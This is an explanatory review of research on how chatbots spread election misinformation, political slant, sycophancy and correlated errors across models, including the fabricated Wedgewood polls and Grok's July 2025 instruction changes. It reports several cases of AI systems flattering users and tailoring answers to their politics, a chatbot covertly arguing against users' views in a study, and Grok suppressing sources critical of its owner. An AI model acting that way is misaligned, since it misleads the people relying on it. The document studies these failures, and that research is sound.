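Planted material can also reach chatbots through pages that nobody would think to block. In October 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating its surveys of American election races. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that 869 of 151,872 chatbot answers contained Wedgewood's numbers, covering 15 races. None of the 869 cited Wedgewood's own website. Most cited well-known poll aggregators, which had added the firm's figures to their tables, and the chatbots copied those figures correctly. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 such answers presented the fake poll as the latest survey, and none of those reviewed questioned the pollster.

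### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

Voting rules are hard for chatbots to look up. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that the rules differ by state and often by county, and can change between elections. The web therefore has many similar pages that are correct for a different place or year. The best page is usually the state's official election site. But in tests by the States United Democracy Center, a US organisation that works with state officials on elections, ChatGPT and Google's AI products sent voters there less than half the time.

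The 869 answers with fake polls came from a larger project for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which the consultancy Dewey Square Group asked seven AI products about 63 close races. The researchers copied the wording of common searches from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics contained outdated or inaccurate information. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

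Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. On voting questions, about a third of the answers from Anthropic's Claude contained wrong or outdated information, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each of the seven products supplied an equal share of the answers, the other four averaged about 7%. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, which is more dangerous than giving earlier ones because voters could miss the real deadlines.

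In Spanish, 32% of answers to voting questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. When the Spanish answers cited an official source, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish.

The *Washington Post* gave chatbots the harder task of writing whole voter guides. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the newspaper's review of 3,000 of these guides. One guide for Missouri included a Senate seat that was not up for election. Another, for Wyoming, listed municipal candidates as running for federal office; the chatbot seems to have misread a correct page. Much of the false information came from AI-written websites.

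The chatbot failed to identify the congressional district for 48% of exact addresses. Wilkins's article describes this as the error rate, but it doesn't include wrong answers. When the chatbot did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. Out of 100 addresses, then, about 48 got no district, 11 got the wrong one and 41 got the right one. Unlike a voter who gets no district and knows to look elsewhere, a voter who gets the wrong one may study the wrong candidates.

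Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports even higher rates from a study by the company Forum AI. These studies differ mainly in what they counted.

| Source | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | Clear factual error, all questions | 5.1% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | Error that could mislead a voter, logistics questions | 5.9% |
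| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | Outdated or inaccurate fact, logistics questions | 13.9% |
| Wilkins, on the *Washington Post* review | Wrong district, where the chatbot named one | 22% |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | At least one factual error, election questions | Nearly 36% |
| Wilkins, on the *Washington Post* review | No district found for an address | 48% |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | Failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, election questions | 90% |

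The error rate also depends on the task. Software needs a map of boundaries to match an address to a district, and an ordinary web search doesn't provide one. Longer answers also fail more often when a single error counts as a failure. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with three statements is fully correct 94% of the time, but a guide with 30 only 55%.

NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported the IFPG findings on 2 November along with its own test. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic objected that IFPG had reached Claude partly through an API, which lets other software use a model directly, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.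 Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. Meta gave a general statement about its spending on safety, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not reply.

OpenAI said that the experiment was designed to get a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to NPR's own test, in which reporters pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates until four of them produced lists. But it doesn't apply to IFPG's findings on deadlines and voting days, which came from ordinary search questions.

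Few voters were exposed to any of this. A Pew survey in late October, which Wilkins cites, found that 8% of US voters had used a chatbot to look up election information.

### Corrections and curated evidence

If missing pages cause many of these errors, publishing a good page should fix them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested this in an analysis published in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once just before the fact-check appeared and again afterwards.

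Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months, 33 before it published its articles and six after. Many involved pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all treated a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and Grok misidentified a fire near Glasgow's Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

The articles often helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself after publication, and so did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for a victory celebration. Some answers cited Full Fact directly. But two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real after the correction was online. Grok stopped repeating an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

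Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its count. OpenAI objected that Full Fact used an API and supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Google did this after Full Fact contacted it, presumably when most of the corrections had already been published, so the retest doesn't show what users would have seen on the first day.

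Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a larger experiment that separates finding the right page from reading it. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models more than 6,000 political claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated over 18 years. For each claim, the models had to match PolitiFact's rating, choosing from six that ranged from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

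The researchers scored the models with a measure called macro F1. For a single rating, such as "False", precision (P) is the share of the model's "False" labels that match PolitiFact's, and recall (R) is the share of PolitiFact's "False" claims that the model found. The two combine as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.25 has an F1 score of 0.33. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all six ratings, weighting each equally. If the ratings were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.17.

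The models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory alone. Models that reasoned at length before answering gained only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, while Google's often failed to find useful pages. The researchers then built a database of PolitiFact article summaries and gave each model the most relevant summaries. Scores rose by 233% on average, and the best model's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

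The comparison somewhat favors curated evidence, because the summaries came from the same articles that contained the correct ratings. Still, it shows that the models could usually use good evidence once they had it, and that finding it was the larger problem. A curated database can't help with a claim that appeared this morning, because nobody has written an article rating it yet.

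## How can a biased model mislead many people at once?

Suppose a town is about to vote on a bypass, and a resident asks a chatbot whether it is a good idea. The chatbot could mislead her using only true statements. It could select facts that favour one side, mentioning the shorter journeys but not the lost farmland. It could frame the £40 million cost as "an investment" or "a bill for taxpayers". Or it could rely on one-sided sources, such as the construction company's website. Checking whether each statement is true would not reveal this bias. If the chatbot favours the same side whenever residents ask, they all get the same incomplete picture.

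Such failures may be common. The Forum AI results that Bloomberg Government reported imply that at least 54% of chatbots' answers about elections failed the test without containing a factual error. That figure depends on how strictly Forum AI judged bias and sources.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate but slanted text changes opinions. They had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

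Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57. The average was 3.67 when the researchers had told the model to write from a liberal viewpoint and 3.36 when they had told it to write from a conservative one. The effect of the ordinary summaries is less certain because it is small, was not detectable among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and may partly reflect a slant in Wikipedia. The deliberately slanted summaries are better evidence that framing alone can move readers in either direction.

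### Where the slant comes from

Some of a model's bias comes from its training text, which gives some views more space than others. For example, developers trained Grok partly on posts from X, where conspiracy theories are common (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

People's ratings also shape a model's answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the usual method: the model writes four to nine answers to a prompt, people rank them from best to worst, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers like the ones they ranked highly. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts in this way for InstructGPT, an early model. The developer has to decide in its guidelines which political questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion, so a fairly small number of people can influence the answers that millions receive.

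The pages a chatbot retrieves can also be slanted, but so can the links on an ordinary search page. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, and that the two led to state-controlled and state-aligned media at mostly similar rates. An AI summary can even be less slanted than its source. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, a 2026 audit of 41,331 summaries from Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, found them broadly accurate and less politically biased than the original articles.

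A chatbot's slant can also depend on the language of the question, so two neighbours who use the same chatbot in different languages may get different slants. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, and attributes the difference to the dominance of Chinese state media among Mandarin sources.

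The slant also varies by product because developers make different choices. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave substantially more neutral answers to everyday political questions than five other models did.

### Topics that disappear

Post-training can also change which subjects a model mentions. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, measured this by comparing models from eight open families before and after post-training. They asked each model to describe in a sentence the best or most promising way to deal with climate change, using 64 versions of the request and collecting 50 answers to each version. They then extracted the solutions from the answers and sorted them into 48 topics.

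Post-training made renewable energy much more common and made political change and alternative economic systems rarer. Larger models narrowed the range further. The researchers express the changes as odds, meaning the chance that an answer mentions a topic divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds of renewable energy appearing in an answer were about 45 times as high in large post-trained models as in small models before post-training. Peter and colleagues describe this as 45 times "more likely", which overstates the increase. For example, a topic that appears in 20% of answers has odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives about 11.2, which is a probability of 92%, less than five times the original 20%.

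The same thing happened with poverty and homelessness. Post-training multiplied the odds of mentioning universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) by about 27 and divided the odds of mentioning landlord reform by about 22. If each had started with a 20% chance of being mentioned, the chance would have risen to 87% for basic income and fallen to about 1% for landlord reform. Someone who asked only a chatbot might never learn that landlord reform was an option.

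The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the tested models had no web search and answered in one sentence, which left room for only one or two solutions. Dropping a poor idea may also be an improvement. Some omissions also differed between generations of models. Post-training made the open models mention nuclear power less often, but recent commercial models mentioned it much more often. Asking those models to brainstorm first restored some of the lost variety, and a model trained specifically on climate questions kept more of it. Peter and colleagues didn't test whether the narrower answers changed readers' priorities.

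### Grok's instructions in July 2025

An operator can change a chatbot's standing instructions in minutes, which is faster than retraining the model. The software puts these instructions before every user's question, so one new sentence in them can affect every answer.

Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI, the company behind Grok, added instructions for the chatbot to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and praised Hitler. xAI temporarily took it offline. Elon Musk, the company's owner, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Experts told Czopek that the instructions and the training material had both probably contributed. The instructions may not fully explain the posts, because other parts of the system may have changed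 at the same time. Musk had announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok significantly.

Two earlier incidents show the effect of instructions more clearly. In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the instructions and promised to publish them from then on.

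Users noticed the May and July changes quickly because the answers were bizarre and public. The February instruction was less obvious because it only removed some sources from the answers to one question. Users found it by asking Grok to show its reasoning.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The usual explanation is that the people who rate a model's answers for training prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse dangerous decisions. The company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

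A shared slant pushes everyone in the same direction, whereas sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Suppose half the residents of a town rate a proposal at −2 and the other half at +2. If a slanted chatbot moves everyone up by one point, the two groups end at −1 and +3. The average rises by one and the gap between the groups stays at four. If a sycophantic chatbot moves each group one point further from zero, they end at −3 and +3. The gap grows to six but the average doesn't change, so a pollster who tracked only the average would miss the effect.

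Timoneda tested whether chatbots treat users differently in this way. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, an imaginary user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

- OpenAI's GPT answered everyone and leaned towards each user's view.
- Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone.
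- Anthropic's Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, without adopting the conservatives' view.
- Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

All six systems adapted their answers to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their developers presumably chose to make them more restrained on politics. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position whoever was asking. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. These results suggest that sycophancy mostly affects contested opinions and is less likely to make a model abandon a well-established fact.

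A model can pick up a user's leanings from an opinion or from a label such as "conservative". *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varied the two separately and found that giving the model both shifted its answers by less than the sum of the two separate effects.

A sycophantic chatbot can also mislead people with true examples, by choosing ones that support what they already believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Suppose the rule is "even numbers" and someone guesses "multiples of four". A chatbot designed only to agree would offer 8, 12 and 16, which fit both the rule and the guess, so they can't reveal the mistake. The number 6 would reveal it, because it is even but not a multiple of four. An ordinary GPT chatbot hindered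 people as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Both made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their wrong answers. People did better when they saw random examples that fit the true rule.

### Do slanted answers change opinions?

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, discuss political questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers had instructed the model to be liberal, conservative or neutral, without telling the participants. The first task used obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of shifting further in the conservative direction as those who talked to the neutral one.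 For Republicans, talking to the liberal model instead of the neutral one cut those odds by more than half.

In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Participants who recognised the bias were no less affected by it.

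A slanted AI search summary can change people's attitudes without any conversation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Compared with a page without a summary, a summary that stressed benefits made people's attitudes more favorable by 0.25 standard deviations, and one that stressed harms made them less favorable by 0.27. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. Only the summaries that stressed harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

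These experiments guaranteed that people saw slanted material on a subject the researchers chose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. The researchers built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an unaltered version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

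Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to argue. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to the site. When the subject did come up, the chatbot usually spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

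An ordinary biased chatbot needn't steer the conversation, because users bring up the subject themselves. A smaller test in the same study resembles that situation more closely than the main comparison does. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or evenly. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

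| Source | What people saw | Compared with | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | GPT-4o's ordinary history summaries | Wikipedia | 0.14 |
| Xu and colleagues | A slanted search summary | No summary | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Velez and colleagues | A favourable chatbot on a set subject | A balanced chatbot | 0.17 |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | A chat about autumn | 0.36 |
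| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of covert argument | An unaltered chatbot | 0.03 |

The danger is therefore greatest on subjects that people ask about directly. Few questions to chatbots are about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

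Warning people that a chatbot is biased can weaken the influence of its bias, but also of its good advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question contradicted the consensus among economists. A three-round conversation with ChatGPT substantially reduced these misconceptions, but it was less persuasive when people had first read that the chatbot was biased. A public warning about a biased chatbot could therefore make some people less likely to give up their mistaken views.

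### Measuring slant and defining neutrality

Researchers usually measure a model's political slant with a questionnaire, and most models come out on the left. Timoneda cites one study in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. But the result depends on the test. In another study Timoneda cites, most models leaned left on questionnaires, but their votes on 48 real Swiss referendums were moderate.

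The political lean of a model's answers also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the models had no information about the person asking, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

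The smaller shift for progressives may be partly because the models had less room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest another reason, that the models already assumed the questioner leaned left. When asked who was likely to be asking the questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. They also predicted that this person wanted the Democratic answer 75% of the time. These replies may not reveal how a model produces its answers, but they are consistent with the smaller shift. The models do lean left on the standard test, but a conservative who mentions her politics may never see that lean.

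Developers' tests mostly vary the question instead of the user. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts in five versions with different slants, and Anthropic uses paired prompts that ask for opposing positions. Either test could miss a chatbot that adapts its answers to the user. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that, on abortion, the newer version no longer adapted to liberals but still adapted to conservatives. A single bias score would have hidden this change.

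It is also unclear what a neutral model should do. If neutrality means treating everyone alike, Gemma's refusal to discuss abortion qualifies, but it gives users no information. If it means having no slant on average, a model that agrees with every user could qualify, though each would get a one-sided answer. Giving both sides equal space works for some moral disputes, but on climate change it would make a well-supported finding look doubtful. Even the neutral model in Fisher and colleagues' experiment moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on some topics. Governments that demand neutral models would have to choose among these definitions, and a chatbot could meet one but not another.

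## Do different people and different models get the same wrong answer?

A chatbot's false answer becomes a shared false belief only if other people get the same answer. Researchers have tested whether this happens by asking one model the same question repeatedly and by comparing the errors of models from different companies. Most of these tests use models without web access, so they measure errors that come from training.

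### Repeating the question

Some of the clearest evidence comes from programming, where false answers are easy to check. Programmers build on packages, ready-made software that they download by name from public registries. When a model writes code, it sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found more than 205,000 distinct invented names in code from 16 models. They then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each on the same model. Of the invented names, 43% came back all ten times and 39% never did.

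Some invented names therefore appeared only once, while others came up as consistently as a correct answer would. Criminals can register a recurring false name and wait for programmers to download their malware. But the test used models that are long out of date, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. It also repeated each prompt word for word, and different people rarely phrase a question identically.

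*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed a test with more natural variation. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course wrote their own prompts and put hard multiple-choice questions to models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, collecting 50 answers to each question. On 28% of the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who asked, meaning that at least 80% of the answers agreed and at most 30% were correct. On average, only two or three people asked each question, so the result shows only that errors recur across a few people's prompts.

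The order of the options explains part of the repetition. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of them. Some of the answer keys may also have been wrong.

Open questions have many more possible wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, presumably because nothing in the training text favoured one of them. An error is more likely to recur when the training text does favour it, as when thousands of old pages give last year's tax threshold. Most people who ask about that threshold could then get the same wrong figure, even if they word the question differently.

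### Asking another company's model

Someone who doubts one chatbot can ask another, but this helps only if the second chatbot makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a comparison of 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

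Random choice is an easy standard to beat, because even unrelated people would be drawn to the same tempting wrong options. More worryingly, the more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is possibly because better models no longer make the easy, scattered mistakes, so their remaining errors are mainly on questions with a tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key.

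Models that get the same question wrong do not always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that 37 models all got wrong. On some of these questions, every model picked the same one of nine wrong options. On others, the models' choices were nearly as scattered as random guesses.

In Ding's small comparison with newer models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those. Chance would have produced about five matches, given how often each model chose each letter. For the more capable Claude Opus 4.7, the overlap was small enough to be a coincidence.

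Invented package names are a stricter test, because a model can produce almost any name, so two models are unlikely to match by luck. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Together the models invented 2,282 names. For an average pair of models, 22% of the names invented by either were invented by both.

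All five models invented the same 104 package names. These were under 5% of the distinct invented names, but Churilov's counts imply that they accounted for 42% of all recommendations of non-existent packages. Churilov suggests that every company's model may learn the informal package names that tutorials often use, and that models may extend a naming pattern to packages that don't follow it.

Different companies' models also give similar answers to questions that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Different models' answers to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They reported that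 the time metaphors fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are a poor comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains.

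In the replication by Schaeffer and colleagues, which used 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors for time mentioned a river. Neither study collected answers from people, who might also think of rivers. Comparing time to a river also isn't an error, so this research is better evidence that models narrow the range of ideas than that they spread the same falsehoods.

### Counting independent sources

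If sources tend to make the same errors, consulting several of them is worth less than it seems. Suppose each source's estimate has an error with variance σ², which measures how widely the errors scatter. The average of n independent estimates has an error with variance σ²/n, because the errors partly cancel out. If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, the variance is larger:

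σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The n correlated sources are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how strongly different models' forecasting errors correlate. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded, estimated the probability of events in 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% for something that didn't happen had an error of 0.7. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after Spiro excluded questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

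Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent sources. (Spiro gives about 1.3, but by this formula even an unlimited number of such models would count as only 1.3.) Earlier research that Spiro cites puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people count as about 2.1 independent sources.

The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share false beliefs. If two cautious forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would correlate perfectly, because on each event both would be off by 0.5 in the same direction. This would happen even if neither was misinformed. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the human figure comes from other studies.

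Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a different task. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent sources. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the possible answers barely changed the result. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, the nine counted as 1.9.

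Across this task and two similar ones, simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent sources. This comparison favours people because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If most of them misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake was scored as correct.

Newer forecasting models may differ in their errors in ways that make their forecasts more useful to combine. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 94 questions settled after their training data ended. Douven trained a statistical program on older questions to combine the models' forecasts, and the combined forecasts beat those of every individual model. The program tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and hardly favoured the more accurate ones.

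The improvement was modest in absolute terms. Douven scored forecasts by their average squared error, so lower is better. The best combination scored 0.241, while answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Part of the gain may therefore have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious.

### Did human forecasters pick up the models' errors?

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people who forecast on Metaculus. This second study used 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the forecasters' combined estimate from before that month with their first estimate after 1 February 2023. If people had been copying chatbots, their estimates should have moved towards the models' forecasts.

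People's estimates did move slightly towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But they were also moving towards the actual outcomes, as expected when news comes in. After Spiro accounted for this, people had moved only about 2% of the distance towards the models' forecasts, which is statistically indistinguishable from no movement. The plausible range ran from 3% away to 7% towards. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out a small influence.

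The setting also made it unlikely that chatbots influenced the forecasters. Metaculus forecasters are experienced, and their combined estimates were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. None of those models existed in February 2023, so the forecasters could have consulted only earlier ones, and ChatGPT had been available for about two months. We can therefore infer little from the result about how ordinary users respond to chatbots now.

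In the third study, Spiro compared the kinds of events that people and models misjudged. Before ChatGPT's release, both overestimated the chance of technological events by an average of 25 percentage points. Across five subject areas, the correlation between people's average errors and the models' fell from 0.87 before the release to −0.28 afterwards. The correlation should have risen if people had been absorbing the models' errors.

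Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. The timing is consistent with this, since people made these errors before the models existed. But a correlation based on five subject areas is very uncertain, and the change after ChatGPT's release could easily be chance. If Spiro is right, a chatbot will often repeat a mistake its user already makes, and the user may take this as independent support.

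### False corroboration

Suppose a man wants to know whether he can drink alcohol with a new medicine, and he considers yes and no equally likely. He asks two independent sources that are each right 90% of the time, and both answer yes. A source is nine times as likely to answer yes if yes is correct, so each answer multiplies the odds by nine. The odds that he can drink safely are now 81 to 1. If the second source had just repeated the first, the odds would stay at 9 to 1. He would then have a one in ten chance of being wrong, but if he believed the sources were independent, he would think it was one in 82.

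Two chatbots usually fall somewhere between full independence and pure repetition. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. For sources with error rates p₁ and p₂, it is

probability that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ and both are right with probability 0.81 + 0.09ρ. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the odds that an answer they agree on is correct.

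| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Both wrong | Both right | Odds that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 81% | 81 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 83.3% | 26 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 85.5% | 16 to 1 |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 87.9% | 11 to 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 to 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.25 cuts the odds the man thinks he has by about two-thirds. Switching to another company's model may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity instead of its written answers. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because, as the formula shows, the share also depends on how often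 each model is wrong. An accurate second model can therefore be a better check than a less accurate one whose errors are more independent.

A shared web page can also make a false claim look independently confirmed. A voter who saw one of the fabricated Wedgewood polls in a chatbot's answer and then found the same figures on a poll aggregator's website would have seen one source twice. Invented academic references can gain credibility in a similar way once published papers cite them.

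### The monoculture argument and its limits

The worry about shared errors goes back to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*. In farming, a monoculture is a single crop variety planted everywhere, so one disease can ruin every field. Kleinberg and Raghavan applied the idea to decisions such as hiring. If every employer ranks applicants with the same algorithm, an applicant it misjudges has no chance anywhere. If employers judged applicants separately, one might notice what the others missed.

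Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been random and independent, that share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, and accurate employers would all have rejected them too. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more choice about where to work.

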